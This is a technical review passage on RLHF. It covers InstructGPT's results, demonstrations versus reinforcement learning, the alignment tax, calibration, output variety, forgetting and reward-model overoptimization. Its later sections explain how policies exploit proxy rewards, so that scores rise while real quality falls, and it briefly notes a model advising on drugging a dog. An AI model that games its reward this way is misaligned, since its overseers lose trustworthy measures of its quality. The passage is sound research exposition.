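The bias tests compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, such as a mechanic saying that "he" or "she" has finished a repair. A model with no preference gives each sentence a probability of 0.5, for an entropy of 1 bit, while an 80–20 split gives 0.72 bits. Lower entropy counts as more bias. InstructGPT scored nearly the same as GPT-3, but when the prompt asked for a respectful completion it scored lower, with 0.696 against 0.796 on Winogender and 0.243 against 0.362 on CrowS-Pairs. Entropy measures how strongly a model favors one sentence, not which one it favors. The lower scores may therefore mean only that InstructGPT was more certain of its choices, and Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which sentences it favored.

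### New kinds of request and simple mistakes

InstructGPT also followed some instructions of kinds that hardly appeared in its fine-tuning data, including questions about code and requests in other languages. This matters because labelers cannot demonstrate every task. However, the researchers gave only a handful of examples and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded on such instructions. In the code example from the first section, its explanation of the list was relevant but not quite correct. When the researchers asked for the frog story in Swedish, it wrote the story in English but kept calling the frog "the groda", using the Swedish word.

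InstructGPT made some basic errors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that "some experts believe" it helps the brain leave its altered state. It added that no hard evidence supported these theories but never rejected the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspected the training set had too few questions with false premises. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT said nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed several possibilities, including the pumpkin's complete destruction. The researchers proposed having people search for prompts that cause such errors and adding those prompts to the training data.

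InstructGPT also did worse when a request combined several constraints, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or asked for a summary with an exact number of sentences. Small models can now do much better at such tasks. *Light-IF* (2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on IFEval and IFBench, which test how well models follow explicit constraints.

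Another example shows that InstructGPT still had some tendency to continue text. A labeler asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. GPT-3 wrote the recipe's next step, an instruction to bake the dish at 350°. InstructGPT began with almost the same line and then produced the list, with quantities such as "8 zucchini" and "1 pound ground beef" that were not in the recipe.

### How far to trust the preference results

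The main results depend on the judgment of labelers whom OpenAI hired and instructed, many of whom had also produced the training data. This gave the model an advantage, because it was trained to please many of the same people who judged it. The best check on this is the comparison with held-out labelers, who had similar preferences but came from the same two companies. Neither group had written the customers' prompts, so a labeler could misread what a customer wanted and then reward a model for the same misreading.

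The result is somewhat more convincing because the final evaluation used a different order of priorities from training, so InstructGPT was not judged by the exact standard it had learned.

The researchers also used the reward model's scores to choose the final SFT, FLAN and T0 models and GPT-3's prefix for the comparison, which probably helped these baselines by selecting the versions closest to the labelers' preferences. The researchers chose the final InstructGPT models by human ratings. Choosing the highest of several noisy ratings tends to overstate the winner's quality, but at 175 billion parameters there were only two learning rates to choose from, so the effect is unlikely to explain much of the 85% win rate.

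A more serious concern is that Ouyang and colleagues did not correct their win rates for length, although Stiennon and colleagues had done so for summaries. This concern applies less to the yes-or-no labels, because a longer answer has more room for invented facts, and InstructGPT still had fewer answers with invented facts than GPT-3.

The published figures also come from research models. OpenAI says it trained the versions customers used on the same human feedback, but with a slightly different method.

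### Demonstrations or reinforcement learning

InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model is the most direct measure of what the reward model and PPO added. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 4.9 for the SFT model and 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

But the two models also differed in their data. The demonstrations covered only 1,430 customer prompts, while the rankings covered 26,584 and PPO used 31,144. InstructGPT therefore learned from many more requests like those in the test. Ouyang and colleagues did not train an SFT model on demonstrations for all those prompts, so some of the 73% may reflect better coverage of customers' requests rather than the method.

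*AlpacaFarm* (2023) measures how much each training stage contributed in a smaller model. The researchers started from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, and collected comparisons between answers that a fine-tuned version gave to 10,000 prompts. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting models with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

| Training | Win rate against DaVinci003 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.5% |
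| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then more SFT on preferred answers | 37.9% |
| SFT on 10,000, then best-of-1,024 | 50.7% |
| SFT on 10,000, then PPO | 55.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning provided 38 of the 49 percentage points gained, and PPO provided the other 11. Neither training on five times as many demonstrations nor imitating the preferred answers could replace PPO, so the reward model evidently captured information from the comparisons that imitation did not.

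Part of this was a preference for length. The average answer grew from 278 characters after supervised fine-tuning to 570 with best-of-16, and PPO also made answers much longer. Evaluators favored long answers, which helps explain why the 7-billion-parameter PPO model beat ChatGPT in the same experiment, an implausible result. The researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, ChatGPT's win rate in a similar automatic test was 89%, compared with 44% for the PPO model.

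The strongest case for demonstrations came the same month. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good demonstrations should be enough for that later training. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from online forums and how-to articles and wrote 200 of the others themselves.

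Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They judged its answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003 65% of the time, those of Google's Bard 58% of the time and those of GPT-4 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model the researchers trained from the same base on 52,000 examples. In smaller experiments, filtering the examples for quality helped, but increasing their number up to sixteenfold did not. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45% to 76%.

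LIMA shows that reinforcement learning is not necessary for a competent assistant. Reinforcement learning might have improved it further, but Zhou and colleagues never tried this, and comparing LIMA with DaVinci003 can't isolate the effect because the two had different base models. The percentages also include ties, and crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. LIMA was also less reliable. It responded safely to 80% of sensitive prompts but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it gave advice on sedatives to a user who wanted to drug a neighbor's dog. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer, and that writing such careful examples is hard to scale.

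A more basic objection is that preferences may not reflect whether answers are correct. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with the LIMA paper's instructions, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. It favored the chatbot style even when the answers were wrong. On questions that required combining several facts, the judge favored the more accurate model, so win rates are not always this misleading.

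Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors leveled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. This is evidence against the idea that a few demonstrations teach everything, but it is not evidence for reinforcement learning, because all the improvement came from more demonstrations.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the hypothesis more precise by isolating the part of an aligned model's behavior that researchers can reproduce by changing only the base model's last layer. This part mostly organizes the answer, for example by starting with "To find" and proceeding in numbered steps. It improves some answers but is not enough for good performance on mathematics problems.

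In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure how much information it takes to adapt a model by looking for the shortest program that brings it up to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of new parameters. With the base version of Olmo 3 7B, they reached at most 68.5% on IFEval, using a program of about 3 megabytes. After the developers' full post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference.

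This supports a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which pretraining makes good instruction following possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. Post-training also raised the best score of another model, SmolLM3, from 49.6% to 70.5%. But the measured program lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist, and both models were trained on IFEval's training data during post-training. Olmo 3's post-training also combined demonstrations with other methods, so the result does not separate their effects.

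Why reinforcement learning helps at all is a theoretical puzzle, because a reward model contains no more information than the comparisons it learned from, and the policy's own answers add none. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested several explanations and found the most support for the idea that a simple reward model can be learned from limited data when good answers are easier to recognize than to write. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that score well under that reward model, which is a much smaller set than all possible policies.

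*What Broke & Why* (2026), which draws practical lessons from training with reinforcement learning, similarly argues that imitation can teach anything a person can demonstrate, but not tasks where people can only judge the result. The search agent it describes still needed supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, because its early output was too malformed to grade.

Recent comparisons of the two methods disagree, partly because "demonstrations" can mean very different things. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that such comparisons are ill-defined unless researchers state where the demonstrations came from. Imitation can be efficient if the demonstrations already cover the desired behavior, but if none of them show it, the supervised loss gives the model no way to discover it. LIMA's demonstrations were carefully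 chosen human writing. AlpacaFarm's came from a language model that already followed instructions, so some of the credit for its supervised stage belongs to the training that produced that model.

Results from 2025 and 2026 depend on this choice of data. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter learned verifier beat supervised fine-tuning on answers from a stronger 120-billion-parameter model. The gap was larger in mathematics, where the supervised training made the model worse. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its reasoning model gained from supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn. Further imitation of the preferred answers hurt that model, while DPO on the same comparisons helped. Reinforcement learning then achieved more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

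Better demonstrations can improve factual accuracy as much as the later stages of training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) checked the claims in answers from Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each stage of its training. The model made more supported claims after DPO, though it also refused more often. A larger share of its claims were supported after reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the same base model only on demonstrations that matched what it already knew. On a test that asks models to write about subjects from real users' chatbot conversations, this new model made about as many supported claims as the official model, and a larger share of its claims were supported than at any stage of the official model's training. The researchers did not test whether adding reinforcement learning for factual accuracy would improve the new model further.

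## Effects on other abilities, calibration and variety

Training a model to give answers that labelers prefer can make it worse at tasks they never judged. In InstructGPT, PPO lowered scores on several standard language tests, a loss OpenAI called an alignment tax. Researchers have since measured two less visible effects. Models trained on preferences tend to be overconfident, and their answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The lower test scores were largely due to the training method used in 2022, but the other two effects have also appeared in later models trained with different algorithms.

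### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found the clearest losses on four tests. SQuADv2 consists of questions about a passage, some of which the passage does not answer. DROP questions require simple reasoning about a passage, such as working out which age group in a city is the second largest. Answers on both tests get partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. In HellaSwag, the task is to identify the most plausible continuation of a short description. The fourth test is French-to-English translation, scored by overlap with a reference translation.

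The researchers ran each test with and without worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
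| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored about 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 below it on translation. The SFT model also scored below GPT-3 on most of these tests, so reinforcement learning did not cause the whole drop.

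Part of the loss may have been due to a change in answer format. Without examples in the prompt, the SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3 on DROP, but with examples it scored slightly higher than GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the task. A wordier answer would lose credit when the expected one is just "25 to 44". Format explains less of the PPO model's loss on DROP, since it still scored more than 7 points below GPT-3 with examples.

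PPO improved some scores. On RTE, a small test of whether a statement follows from a passage, it raised accuracy from 56% to 70% when the prompt contained no examples. Ouyang and colleagues still considered the alignment tax important, because a high tax would give developers a reason to use less aligned models that perform better on such tasks.

### Mixing pretraining text back in

The remedy was PPO-ptx, the variant that the paper calls InstructGPT. It adds a term to the PPO objective, so that the policy maximizes

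average of {r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]} + γ × average of ln π(z)

where z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data. The first average is the penalized reward, taken over the policy's own answers to customers' prompts. The second is the original next-token objective, which rises when the model gives ordinary text a higher probability. The coefficient γ sets the balance between them, and the researchers used 27.8.

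Training used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote, or about two million in all, which doubled the training time. With four passages per answer, the policy often became worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. Preliminary runs with 32 passages per answer received better human ratings but took several times as long.

Ouyang and colleagues tested different values of γ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using SQuADv2 and DROP. Values of 20 or more reversed the drops in performance on both tests. Raising γ reduced the reward, but labelers' ratings did not seem to depend much on its exact value, and 27.8 worked well at every model size.

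A stronger KL penalty is a simpler remedy than training on pretraining text, but it reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored the two scores. The researchers tested it without the pretraining text, using GPT-3 itself as the reference model and raising β as high as 2, which is 100 times its usual value. It probably fell short because the KL penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range of language.

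PPO-ptx did not remove all of the performance loss. Ouyang and colleagues report that it still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation, although at 175 billion parameters it trailed on SQuADv2 only when the prompt contained no examples. When they trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for longer, on twice as many answers, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them.

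Adding pretraining text to PPO training, as PPO-ptx does, also reduced truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model gave true answers 54.6% of the time, but the PPO-ptx model did so only 29.7% of the time, about the same as GPT-3's 31.2%. This is why the smallest InstructGPT model was an exception to the general gain in truthfulness. Pretraining text contains many of the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, so training on it may have restored them. At 175 billion parameters the difference was much smaller, with 75.5% for PPO and 71.2% for PPO-ptx.

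A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found no comparable drop in exam performance. The base model and the RLHF model did equally well on multiple-choice questions, averaged over the exams tested. OpenAI did not disclose the training method, so it is unclear whether mixing in pretraining text helped. Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews other evidence, including Anthropic's finding that the drop depends on model size. It also notes that the drop behaves like forgetting and that weight averaging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, reduces it.

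### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took the probability that the model gave to each option as its confidence. The base model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The model had lost little knowledge, since its exam accuracy had not changed.

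The two training objectives treat uncertainty differently. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is correct 70% of the time and B is correct otherwise, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. If the model gives A a probability of p, the average loss in next-token training is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, the calibrated value. If reinforcement learning instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1.

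A KL penalty only partly prevents this. With β = 0.1 and a calibrated reference model, the best policy would give A odds of (0.7/0.3) × e^((0.7 − 0.3)/0.1) ≈ 127, or a probability of about 99%, even though the model would be right only 70% of the time.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) provides evidence for this explanation. The study measures calibration over the meanings of answers, so two wordings of the same answer count together. Base models were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning, even with a billion parameters or fewer. The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023. The base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the version that also had DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, so the problem is not specific to PPO.

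RLHF can also inflate the confidence a model expresses in words, because reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of their quality.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues describe miscalibration across different models and alignment methods in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. To correct it, they fine-tune the models again on multiple-choice questions, adding a penalty for the gap between confidence and accuracy to the ordinary supervised loss. Alignment therefore still harms calibration in methods other than the 2022 recipe, but the harm is at least partly repairable. The measurements described here cover GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

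### Variety

Less variety in its answers makes a model less useful for brainstorming and fiction, and for any method that draws several answers in the hope that one is good. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both this loss of variety and a benefit, better performance on unfamiliar inputs. They trained LLaMA 7B on Stiennon and colleagues' data to summarize Reddit posts, took instruction-following models from AlpacaFarm, and used GPT-4 to judge the outputs.

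RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For summaries, its lead was about as large on news articles as on Reddit posts, so it performed better overall but did not generalize better. The generalization benefit was clearest on instructions with several dependent steps, where performance dropped much less with RLHF than with supervised fine-tuning.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in wording and on an automatic measure of meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted or implied one another, showed no meaningful difference. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF. Best-of-16 did not make summaries of different posts more alike on the first two measures, so the reward model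 alone cannot explain that effect.

For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety between the AlpacaFarm models. They suspected their measures, designed for short texts, did not suit longer answers.

Strengthening the KL penalty lowered both performance and the variety of summaries of the same post, even though it should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. RLHF's tendency to exaggerate small majorities is one reason to expect a loss of variety, but if that were the cause, a stronger penalty should help. Kirk and colleagues could not say whether the trade-off was fundamental or a defect of current methods.

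More recent work attributes more of the loss of variety to the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows Olmo 3, an open model family with released versions from every training stage. Its Think and Instruct lines both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning but used different data, while a third line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The study covers 13 models and 15 tasks. The effect of a given training method on variety depended on the earlier data, so the loss cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. The loss was in the models' parameters and was not caused by writing out reasoning before answering.

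*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) concerns a related problem, in which post-trained models default to one perspective and become harder to steer toward others with prompts.

Proposed remedies for the loss of variety change the training objective. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) points to entropy constraints, which discourage a model from putting nearly all its probability on a few outputs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes both variety and quality goals of reinforcement learning. Such methods are needed because a model's average score can rise while its outputs become less varied. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that during standard reinforcement learning on mathematics, the chance of solving a training problem at least once in 32 attempts declined, even though the model kept learning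 new solutions.

### Forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

That decline is a form of forgetting, in which training damages an ability the model already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning damage unrelated abilities. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested it on six other benchmarks, including HellaSwag and IFEval. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached.

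The model's scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as it learned the new task with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill on the new task only with substantial forgetting, which was worst in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the model. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.4, another correct answer 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.5. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers and rewards both correct ones, so their probabilities tend toward 0.8 and 0.2, a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the starting model. If the demonstrations contain only the second correct answer, supervised fine-tuning moves its probability toward 1, a divergence of 2.30 nats. Both resulting policies solve the task. The researchers prove, under simplifying conditions, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail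 reward arrives at the successful policy closest to the starting model.

They then tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in parameters accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recommends KL divergence as a practical estimate of forgetting because developers can compute it without testing the old tasks.

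Two further experiments suggest that the training data matter more than the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the image classifier the correct labels closest to its existing predictions, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The advantage therefore came from training on the model's freshly generated answers rather than from learning from wrong ones.

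InstructGPT seems to contradict this result, since its PPO model did worse than its SFT model on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. The difference in rewards may explain why. Training with a pass-or-fail reward changes a policy little once it succeeds, whereas a learned score can usually go higher, so training can keep changing the policy. InstructGPT's PPO also started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning. The KL experiment is harder to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' account, because even a penalty 100 times stronger did not fully restore the lost scores. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test their account on the largest models.

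*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but explains this somewhat differently. Supervised fine-tuning spreads probability over all the demonstrated answers, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on a few good ones. In simulations with simple bell curves, reinforcement learning preserved old peaks better when the starting policy had several, which is probably closer to a language model. When the starting policy had a single peak, reinforcement learning caused more forgetting, as might be expected from concentrating probability on fewer answers.

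*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives further evidence for training on fresh answers. In its method, a model trains on its own answers, with a version of itself as the teacher. On a coding task, this method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers led to less learning and more forgetting.

But supervised fine-tuning does not have to cause so much forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of it to demonstration tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. Leaving those tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the study's benchmarks. Forgetting also depends on the source of the demonstrations. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model were both trained on a larger Qwen model's answers, and forgetting was much more widespread in the Gemma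 model. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside its training data, the Qwen model even outperformed models trained with reinforcement learning.

Two papers also challenge the claim that reinforcement learning generalizes while supervised fine-tuning memorizes. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent memorization to training on prompts with fixed wording. Supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when it used varied prompts and written reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can generalize better when it uses a carefully mixed dataset and as many sampled answers as reinforcement learning.

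Some of the reported gap may also come from how researchers choose training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) points out that several studies of forgetting used a fixed recipe or the learning rate that scored best on the new task. A smaller learning rate can preserve more general ability with a similar gain on the new task, so a developer who tests only the new task may choose a learning rate that causes unnecessary forgetting.

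## When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

The alignment tax falls mostly on tasks that labelers never judged, but training against a reward model can also worsen answers on the tasks they did judge, even as the scores for those answers keep rising. The score that training maximizes is the proxy reward. Researchers check the result against the gold reward, a better standard such as labelers' own choices or the score of a more reliable model. Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher proxy reward stops bringing a higher gold reward. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

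### Reddit summaries pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested this on summarization. They trained several policies with PPO against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that the policies ended at different distances from the supervised model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit users had written.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and then their preference for them declined. Eventually, labelers tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. One policy in the series had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point, or more than 5 nats per token for a 48-token summary. The policies behind the paper's main results stopped at 14 and 18 nats.

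The problem also occurs with standard automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to pick the best of n summaries, quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than when they used the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labelers about which summary was better in about 57% of pairs written by the supervised models, but in only about 50% of pairs written by the feedback-trained models, which is no better than chance. A metric's accuracy can therefore depend on which policy wrote the text.

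### A model in place of the labelers

Mapping the whole curve with human labels would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score served as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and measured the gold reward throughout.

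One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", where a very small proxy reward model (12 million parameters) ranked the answers. The top-ranked of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top-ranked of 1,000 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The top-ranked of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. Results for single questions are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold reward here is also an imperfect model, as the pothole's score illustrates.

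### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. They set the initial policy's average reward to zero and found that one formula fit best-of-n and another fit reinforcement learning:

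best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The values differ between the two methods.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum reward, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. The gold reward is 1 there and falls back to its starting value of 0 at d = 4, or 16 nats.

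For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d ≈ 4.5 and raises the reward to 1.79. After the peak, the gold reward falls more slowly than for best-of-n, and the gain disappears at e times the peak distance. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

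Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rose roughly in proportion to d.

Part of the gap between the two rewards comes from selecting answers on a noisy measure. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and the noise accounts for a quarter of the proxy's variance. If both follow bell curves, answers with proxy scores 2 points above average will be, on average, only 1.5 points above average in gold reward. This kind of selection raises the gold reward less than the proxy score, but still raises it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data,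 for example, the reward model may keep adding points for length well beyond the range where length helps.

### What moved the peak and what did not

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. As they grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so the whole improvement came from the smaller β. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly.

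More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. For both policies, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly identical.

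At a given KL distance, PPO with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward. The penalty worked like early stopping, by keeping the policy from moving as far. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments. InstructGPT did poorly without a penalty, but that doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because its training runs had a set length and the policy may have passed its peak before they ended.

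Distances are also hard to compare across methods. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because it can change a policy in many ways that affect neither reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy reward, the results were much more similar, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

The setup leaves out an important source of error, which is that real labelers can prefer answers that only seem good. The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent and correct by definition. The gold and proxy models were also both from the GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes that people would notice.

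### How much a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If developers have M comparisons and allow the policy to move K nats from its starting point, the average gain in gold reward can be at most

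σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two separate limits, one of which comes from K. Raising the average of a bell curve with standard deviation σ by Δ takes at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats allow a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons, M, limits the expected reward however far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. At best, the comparisons identify the best of the 2pM relevant answers, and the expected maximum of 2pM draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the mean.

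If p is 1 and K is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is σ√(2 ln 20,001) ≈ 4.45σ with 10,000 comparisons and about 5.39σ with 1,000,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only about 21%.

The bound also suggests a limit on how far to let a policy move, because once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), further movement cannot raise the ceiling. In the example, this threshold is 9.9 nats with 10,000 comparisons and 14.5 nats with a million. These figures cannot be used directly as limits for PPO, because much of its KL divergence comes from changes that do not affect the reward.

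Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order, even with noisy labels. But their theory explains only why the gold reward levels off, not why it falls. In their construction, the proxy reward is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, so maximizing it never makes answers worse on average. Real reward models estimate the gold reward less accurately than the data allow, which causes the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves.

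The experiments again used a model as the gold standard, this time a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from a small Qwen model. They then drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach using each proxy to select answers.

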